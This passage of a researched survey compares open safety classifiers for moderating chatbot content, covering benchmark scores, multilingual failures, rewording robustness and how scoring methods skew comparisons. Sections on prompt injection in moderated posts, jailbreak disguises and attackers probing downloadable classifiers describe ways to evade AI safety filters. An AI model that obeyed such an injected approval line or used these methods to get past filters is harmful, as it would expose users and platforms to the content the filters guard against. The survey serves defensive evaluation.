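| GPT-4o mini | 80.3% | 91.0% | 57.3% |
| LlavaGuard 7B, given Google's policies | 80.0% | 85.8% | 57.0% |

A classifier can have perfect recall and still be of little use. GPT-4o mini caught every violent image in the test, but its precision was 40%. Since 32% of the images were violent, it must have flagged about 70% of the nonviolent ones.

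The test images, about 500 per policy, came from Google's own generation process, which favours ShieldGemma 2. The researchers also tested on 603 images from UnsafeBench, an outside dataset, after relabelling them under Google's policies. On these images, ShieldGemma 2's F1 for sexual content was only 64.2%, though GPT-4o mini's was 57.1%. For violence, ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged 4.1% of harmless images, compared with 37.5% for GPT-4o mini. For dangerous content, it wrongly flagged 11.3%, more than GPT-4o mini (7.7%) or plain Gemma 3 (6.2%). It caught every dangerous image, while the other two caught 80%, but few images were still labelled dangerous after the relabelling.

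ShieldGemma 2 cannot reliably classify harm that comes from combining a picture with the words printed on it, as in many memes. It also classifies one image at a time, without the surrounding conversation. Operators can supply their own policies, but Google fine-tuned the model only on the original three, and the *ShieldGemma 2 model card* warns that the results are highly sensitive to how operators word a policy.

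### Reasoning from a written policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025 for developers who need to write their own rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts it with traditional classifiers, which are trained on thousands of labelled examples without the policy that the labellers followed. Such a classifier infers the rules from the differences between examples marked safe and unsafe. When the policy changes, the developer has to retrain it, usually after collecting new labels.

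Llama Guard and ShieldGemma fall in between, because both take a policy as input, but each was trained mainly on one company's judgements about a few kinds of harm.

A developer gives gpt-oss-safeguard a policy and some content to classify. A gaming forum's policy, for example, might define which posts count as discussing cheating. The model reasons about how the policy applies to a post, then gives its conclusion. If the reasoning shows that the model misread a rule, the developer can reword the rule and try again without training the model. The developer can also choose low, medium or high reasoning effort.

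OpenAI first built this kind of classifier for its own use, in a tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained the tool by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its verdict under a policy matched that of human experts. The open version comes in two sizes, both fine-tuned from OpenAI's gpt-oss models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page, the smaller has 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion for each token, and the larger has 117 billion and uses 5.1 billion.

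OpenAI published three sets of results in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

| | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, OpenAI's moderation dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (unreleased) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
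| gpt-oss-120b, before fine-tuning | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before fine-tuning | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

To measure multi-policy accuracy, OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right about all of them. A score below 50% can therefore reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. For example, a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI did not publish the test or the number of policies, so outsiders can't calculate accuracy per policy from its scores.

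Fine-tuning raised multi-policy accuracy by 13.8 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller, but it raised F1 on the public datasets by only 2.5 to 4.2 points. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, gpt-oss-safeguard scores 82.9%, barely above the 82.1% of ShieldGemma 9B, which needs to produce only one word. On ToxicChat, it leads the best ShieldGemma by seven points. The two companies used different instructions and ways of setting thresholds, so small differences mean little. For common harms such as hate and sexual content, a small classifier may do almost as well with much less compute. The better reason to choose gpt-oss-safeguard is to apply a policy that no existing classifier covers.

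Even then, the policy should be simple. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found that the larger model identified exactly which rules were broken in 38.6% of cases when the rules were independent, but in only 2.0% when some rules had exceptions or extra conditions.

### The costs of reasoning

gpt-oss-safeguard takes time and computation to write out its reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that this makes the model hard to run on everything a large platform receives. OpenAI has also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labeled examples can outperform it. A platform that faces one serious, stable risk and can afford the labels may do better to train a dedicated classifier.

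The reasoning can also contain invented content, including rules that are not in the developer's policy. OpenAI did not directly train the models to produce acceptable reasoning, because it wanted developers to see how the models reach their verdicts. Moderators should check a quoted rule against the policy before using it to explain a decision to a user.

Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes another drawback. The model returns a verdict without a calibrated probability, so the operator has no threshold to adjust. To make the system stricter, the operator has to rewrite the policy and test it again.

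The content under review may also contain a prompt injection, such as a line telling the classifier to approve the post. OpenAI tested whether user messages could make the model produce a phrase that its system instructions had forbidden. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the gpt-oss model it was built from. OpenAI considers this less important because end users are not supposed to talk to the classifier, but they do write the posts it reads. The test used conversations rather than classification tasks, so it shows a possible weakness but does not measure how often an injection in a post would work.

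Developers also have to write the policy, and OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) reports that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. In March 2026 OpenAI released ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, covering subjects such as dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals and romantic roleplay. Developers who choose gpt-oss-safeguard avoid most of the labelling, but they still need some labelled examples to test their policy.

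### Combining fast and slow classifiers

OpenAI runs its own reasoning classifier, Safety Reasoner, on only some content. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first select messages that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner then reviews those. Sometimes it reviews them while the conversation continues, so users don't have to wait, and OpenAI can still step in if Safety Reasoner finds a problem. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with strict policies and heavy use of Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computation.

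The first classifier needs high recall because the reasoning model cannot catch harmful messages that never reach it. Suppose a platform has 100,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and the first classifier catches 95% of the harmful messages but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. It sends 95 harmful and 9,990 harmless messages to the reasoning model, about a tenth of the traffic. If the reasoning model then catches 90% of those harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, the platform ends up with about 86 correct flags and 200 false alarms. The second step raises precision from under 1% to 30%, but it cannot recover the five harmful messages that the first classifier missed.

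Newer models ease the choice by applying a custom policy without writing out any reasoning. *CoPE* (2025) describes a nine-billion-parameter classifier that answers in under a fifth of a second on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, has three billion parameters and gives the probability that the answer is "yes" to a question the operator writes about a text or image. Ponak reports in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that the vast majority of open safety models released in 2026 accept the operator's own policy. A few organisations run fast models and reasoning models at different stages.

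PolicyLM-1.7B, from the moderation company Musubi, is designed even more for speed. It reads a policy and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories in a single pass, whereas ShieldGemma needs a separate run for each. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) describe it in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* as fast enough for live chat, whereas a model that writes out its answer can take seconds per message.

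ROOST and Musubi published the guide in October 2026. It recommends comparing models on accuracy under the operator's own policy, cost at the operator's scale, speed, and how easily the operator can steer them when the policy changes. It also covers when a single model is enough, when to pass a message from a small model to a larger one, and how to set the thresholds for doing so. These questions are sensible, though Musubi has an obvious interest in how the guide presents PolicyLM.

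Accuracy under the operator's own policy is the hardest of these to judge. Ponak notes that a model can do well on a safety test because its built-in judgement matches the rules, but fail when a custom rule departs from that judgement. Musubi acknowledged this problem in an earlier, smaller version of its model. On Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B* page, Musubi says the model decides mostly from the content and does not reliably change its verdict when someone edits a single clause of the policy. It recommends using the model's flags only to decide what a person or a stronger model should review. The default threshold for custom policies is 0.115, so an operator who assumed 0.5 would miss many violations. Operators can check any of these models for the same problem by reversing one rule in the policy and counting how many verdicts change.

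## Outside tests of coverage and robustness

Since late 2025, researchers outside Meta, Google and OpenAI have tested these classifiers on financial jargon, Polish chat logs, Taiwanese slang and reworded answers. Llama Guard missed a lot of harmful material in most of the tests, and in Polish it also flagged many harmless messages. Most of the researchers were presenting their own classifier, so their rankings warrant some caution.

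### Specialised subjects

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a test built from harmful requests that use specialist terms, such as asking a chatbot how to obscure high haircuts. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is for help misrepresenting assets. A classifier that can't interpret the term may fail to flag it.

The researchers, from the Korean university KAIST and KakaoBank, took 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had language models write harmful and harmless prompts around them, along with answers. Three other models labelled the prompts and answers. The test has 964 financial, 771 medical and 540 legal items. Authors with banking experience checked the financial labels and agreed with nearly all of them, but no doctors or lawyers checked the medical and legal labels.

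| F1 on the ExpGuard test | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 59.3% | 46.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.5% | 75.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71.1% | 84.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 17.3% | 9.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 77.4% |
| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 92.7% |

ShieldGemma's F1 on financial prompts was 2.4%, so it must have missed nearly all the harmful ones. If half the prompts were harmful, a classifier that flagged everything would score 67%. ShieldGemma has no category for fraud or unqualified professional advice, so the low score reflects its taxonomy more than its ability to detect harm. Still, a bank that used it with the standard policies would have almost no protection against these requests.

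ExpGuard's lead comes largely from training data that the researchers made in the same way as the test. Without this specialised data, its F1 on prompts fell to 85.3%, about level with WildGuard. Some labels are also debatable. One prompt they call harmful asks how to profit from arbitrage betting (backing every outcome with different bookmakers), which they concede "isn't always illegal".

### Languages other than English

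Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, tested Llama Guard 3 on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts that people had sent to Polish chatbots. Polish is not one of its eight supported languages. Annotators judged each flagged prompt by the categories of the classifier that flagged it, so differences in policy cannot explain the errors. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

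| | Prompts flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 495 | 7.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 | 13.6% |
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 85 | 66 | 19 | 77.6% |

An operator who blocked everything the 8B version flagged would wrongly reject about one message in eleven. This is unusually good evidence about false alarms because the prompts are ordinary traffic. It doesn't measure misses, since nobody labelled the prompts that every classifier passed. Bielik Guard may be precise partly because it flags very little. On a separate set of toxic Polish prompts, nearly all about crime, the same version caught only 55.7%.

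Llama Guard 3 8B had the opposite problem in Taiwan, where it missed many harmful prompts. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested it on 665 prompts based on Taiwanese chatbot logs and forum posts, 133 of them harmful. It missed 58 of the harmful prompts, for a recall of 56%, and wrongly flagged only 14 harmless ones. About 69% of the missed prompts took a form common on Taiwanese forums, in which the writer presents an insult or a harmful request as an idle question. ShieldGemma 9B wrongly flagged under 1% of harmless prompts. The 20b version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which the researchers ran with Llama Guard's policy, wrongly flagged 7%, the most of any model in the test.

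Local slang probably matters more here than the Chinese language itself. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 classifiers on English and Chinese prompts, and 17 had a higher F1 in Chinese. The exception was Llama Guard 4, which scored 57% in Chinese and 69% in English.

A wider comparison in *OpenGuardrails* (2025) uses RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in 28 languages.

| F1 on RTP-LX prompts | English | French | Arabic | Average |
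|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 49.4% | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 37.6% | 36.2% | 44.4% | 41.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.8% | 68.9% | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 76.1% | 73.6% | 59.8% | 61.4% |
| WildGuard | 93.9% | 74.8% | 17.3% | 43.9% |

WildGuard clearly does worse in other languages than in English, and ShieldGemma does too, but by less. Llama Guard does about as badly in English as in other languages. Its poor results more likely come from its rules than from translation, since much of what counts as toxic, such as swearing and rudeness, breaks none of them.

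### Harms outside the taxonomy

Misinformation is harder to place in a taxonomy. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), Khan, Dogan and colleagues, who have no classifier of their own to promote, tested three versions of Llama Guard on 669,280 prompts in eight languages, each asking for an article about a false claim. Of the English prompts, the first version flagged 4.2%, the second 6.1% and Llama Guard 3 42.6%. The researchers attribute the increase in Llama Guard 3 mainly to its new defamation category. That category may cover a false story about a named politician, but no category covers one about falling employment.

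Llama Guard 3 doesn't officially support Igbo, Nepali or Urdu. It flagged 9.1% of the prompts in Igbo, 42.2% in Nepali and 50.3% in Urdu, so its list of supported languages doesn't reliably predict where it will fail.

Khan and colleagues count every unflagged prompt as a failure, which is a harsh standard. One prompt asks for an article about two cases of Marburg virus in a given country, and no classifier can tell from the text whether the cases happened. The researchers also didn't test the classifiers on true claims, so some of Llama Guard 3's improvement may come from flagging unpleasant stories whether or not they are true.

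Another gap in coverage is AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In *AprielGuard* (2025), the software company ServiceNow tested classifiers on 4,326 simulated agent tasks. Llama Guard 4 caught 21% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flagged 32% of the harmless ones. ShieldGemma 9B caught 3% of the harmful tasks. The 20b gpt-oss-safeguard caught 46% and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. ServiceNow's own classifier caught 77% of the harmful tasks, but ServiceNow designed the test and had trained its classifier on agent tasks.

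A classifier that accepts images may still cover them poorly. *PGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.47 for Llama Guard 4 across eight tests of prompts with images, with scores from 0.13 to 0.78.

### Misses and false alarms

ServiceNow also reported recall and false positive rates separately for 44,699 items from 11 public test sets.

| ServiceNow's combined test | Recall | False positive rate |
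|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 52% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 71% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 86% | 14% |
| AprielGuard, without reasoning | 89% | 11% |

Llama Guard missed about a third of the harmful items, and its recall did not improve over three versions. gpt-oss-safeguard missed fewer but raised more than twice as many false alarms. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 messages were harmful, Llama Guard 4 would catch 67 of them and wrongly flag 594 harmless ones, while gpt-oss-safeguard would catch 86 and wrongly flag 1,386.

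Wu and colleagues also found that Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 4 mostly err by missing harm. In their test, however, ShieldGemma raised false alarms much more often than it missed harm, which conflicts with ServiceNow's result. The Taiwanese result is closer to ServiceNow's. The teams used different test material and may have converted ShieldGemma's probabilities into verdicts differently, so an operator can't assume that either pattern will hold in a new product.

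### Rewording an answer

A classifier should give two answers the same verdict if they differ only in wording. Pinneri and Louizos of Qualcomm tested this in *Guarding the Meaning* (2025). They had a language model reword chatbot answers and discard any rewordings that changed the meaning. For each original answer, they checked whether any rewording moved the classifier's score across the 0.5 threshold.

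| Answers with at least one changed verdict | Originally confident it was unsafe | Originally unsure | Originally confident it was safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.5% |

Half the answers that Llama Guard 3 8B confidently judged unsafe had at least one rewording that it judged safe. Rewording almost never changed its verdict on answers it had confidently judged safe. Among confident verdicts, rewording therefore mostly causes the classifier to miss unsafe answers.

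These rates overstate how often any one rewording changes the verdict, because each answer had several chances to flip. The confidently unsafe group was probably small, since its rates include round figures such as 50.00% and 75.00%. The paper's 44.5% average for Llama Guard 3 8B weights the three groups equally, so it isn't the share of all answers that flipped.

The researchers propose fine-tuning the classifier to give all versions of an answer the same score, which doesn't require anyone to label the answers. They calculate one target score for each set of rewordings, then train the model to reduce the average distance between its scores and that target.

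When Pinneri and Louizos used the mean score as the target, the classifiers became more consistent partly by rating everything as safer, and their accuracy fell. They therefore chose the target based on how the scores were spread, after converting them to log-odds. If a few rewordings looked much safer than the rest, they set the target at the 25th percentile of safety, close to the less safe majority. If a few looked much less safe, they used the 75th percentile. For an even spread, they used the 40th, which leans slightly towards caution.

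This reduced the average flip rate from 44.5% to 24.7% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 29.8% to 15.7% for ShieldGemma 9B. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a public set of labelled chatbot answers, rose by two points for Llama Guard and one point for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma had become more consistent but was still right only 49% of the time.

The improvement carried over only partly to styles not in the training data, such as legalese and pirate talk. For Llama Guard 3 8B, flips among confidently unsafe answers fell from 58% to 37%, but flips among confidently safe answers rose from 6.5% to 10%. On such text, an operator would get fewer misses but more false alarms.

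Choi and colleagues found another sign that a prompt's wording can matter more than its meaning. Llama Guard 3 flagged harmful specialist prompts more often after the researchers disguised them with known jailbreaks. They suspect that it detected the jailbreaks but not the harm in the original requests.

### Whether explanations point to the right evidence

Because gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, a reviewer can check why it flagged something. Wu and colleagues tested whether such explanations identify the right passage. They collected 1,993 prompts and had four reasoning models respond, which produced 5,000 examples, each with a prompt, the model's written reasoning and its final answer. Three other language models labelled each part and copied the passage that justified the label. The researchers used the majority label, and people reviewed the cases where no usable passage was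 available.

| F1 of the verdicts | Prompts | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73% | 63% | 66% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67% | 51% | 63% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60% | 59% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87% | 80% | 81% |

gpt-oss-safeguard gave much better verdicts than the other two families, but its evidence hardly matched the annotators' passages. The overlap in words, measured as an F1, was 11% for prompts, 13% for reasoning and 10% for answers. Only two other classifiers in the test explain their verdicts, and neither exceeded 15%.

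The low overlap doesn't prove the explanations are wrong. If the whole explanation counts as evidence, a 150-word explanation that quotes exactly the right ten words could score only about 12.5%. A paraphrase would score even lower.

The classifier gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a harmless overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice, and it passed crude sexual material because it treated the surrounding comic story as harmless. Its explanations showed how it had reached both wrong verdicts. A reviewer should still read the original message, because another classifier in the test reached a correct verdict with an explanation that missed the harmful passage.

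### Why scores conflict

Test sets define harm differently. Qwen3Guard, an open classifier from Alibaba, can label a message safe, controversial or unsafe. ServiceNow scored the 8B version twice, counting "controversial" as safe in a lenient setting and as unsafe in a strict one. On ToxicChat, its F1 was 81% with the lenient setting and 63% with the strict one. On NVIDIA's Aegis test, it was 76% with the lenient setting and 92% with the strict one. Neither setting scored higher on both tests, because their labellers used different thresholds for harm. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the same inconsistency across other tests and classifiers.

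Labellers also disagree within a single test. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that any two of the language models it compared gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of BeaverTails items. *CourtGuard* (2026) relabels some items in several public tests under one set of rules, but acknowledges that the original labels may have been correct under each test's own policy.

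*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on another classifier, reviews 1,420 of that classifier's apparent errors. It concludes that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless messages wrongly labeled as harmful, while only 3% of the apparent false alarms were mislabeled. The developers were judging their own product by their own policy, so 77% is probably too high. Even so, a difference of two or three points between classifiers can easily be smaller than the error in the labels.

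WildGuard's reported F1 on ToxicChat can vary widely with the scoring method. Choi and colleagues report 0.707, almost the same as the 0.708 in Google's ShieldGemma paper. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) reports both 0.813 and 0.571.

The higher figure is a macro F1, which averages the F1 for harmful messages with the F1 for harmless ones. If 70 of 1,000 messages are harmful and a classifier flags 90, 56 of them correctly, its F1 for harmful messages is 0.70. Its F1 for harmless messages is 0.97, since most messages are harmless and it passes nearly all of them. The macro F1 for the same verdicts is therefore 0.84.

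The 0.571 figure comes from a different set of labels. ToxicChat also labels whether each message is a jailbreak attempt. Jailbreak attempts are much rarer than toxic messages, and WildGuard's harm verdict is not a measure of them. If 20 of the 1,000 messages were jailbreaks and the same 90 flags included 15 of them, the macro F1 would be only 0.62. Most of the discrepancy comes from the averaging and the choice of labels, though small differences in settings may account for the rest.

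The policy that testers supply can matter just as much. On ToxicChat, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b has an F1 of 79.9% in OpenAI's results and 70% in ServiceNow's, which used the policy ServiceNow had written for AprielGuard. A model that follows the supplied policy will lose points whenever that policy differs from the rules used to label the data.

Choi and colleagues, ServiceNow, and Stepanov and Smechov all presented rival classifiers and chose the tests and settings, but their own classifiers did not always score highest. Qwen3Guard narrowly beat AprielGuard in ServiceNow's combined safety test, and an NVIDIA model narrowly beat the best version of Opir on average. Opir did best on WildGuard's prompt test, but its developers had trained it on part of WildGuard's training data. The Opir paper includes no results for Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or gpt-oss-safeguard.

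Comparisons are more trustworthy when the testers built none of the classifiers being compared. ServiceNow found that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b catches more harm than Llama Guard 4, and so did Wu and colleagues, who had no classifier of their own in the test.

### Whether published weights help attackers

Someone who wants to get harmful requests past a filter can download an open classifier, test as many messages as they like and see the exact score for each. The filter's operator cannot detect this testing. A company that runs a closed classifier can limit the number of attempts, record them and suspend accounts. Wu and colleagues have shown that deliberate evasion works against open classifiers.

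The risk is greatest for operators who use a popular classifier unchanged, because a message that gets past the attacker's copy will probably get past theirs too. Fixes also spread more slowly than in a closed service, which its owner can update for every customer at once, because each operator of an open classifier has to install the new version.

Attackers can also probe closed classifiers, though more slowly, through public APIs like those Choi and colleagues used to send their test prompts to OpenAI, Microsoft and Perspective. Rehearsing an attack takes more effort and is easier to detect when the weights are private, but these tests don't measure by how much.

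Published weights also let researchers repair the classifiers. Pinneri and Louizos used them to retrain Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Chu and colleagues compared only open-weight models so that others could reproduce their results, then fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B on 16,267 Taiwanese prompts using a single GPU. Recall rose from 56% to 94%, and the false positive rate fell from 2.6% to 0.2%. Training on only 1,078 prompts gave 98% recall and a false positive rate of 1.7%. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the gain in live use would probably be smaller.

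The case for releasing classifiers openly is stronger when the concern is ordinary errors than when it is determined attackers. Secrecy would not have helped the Polish users whose harmless messages Llama Guard flagged. An operator who expects attackers can fine-tune an open classifier and keep the new weights private. Attacks that work on the public version are then less likely to work on the private one, though some of the original weaknesses may remain.
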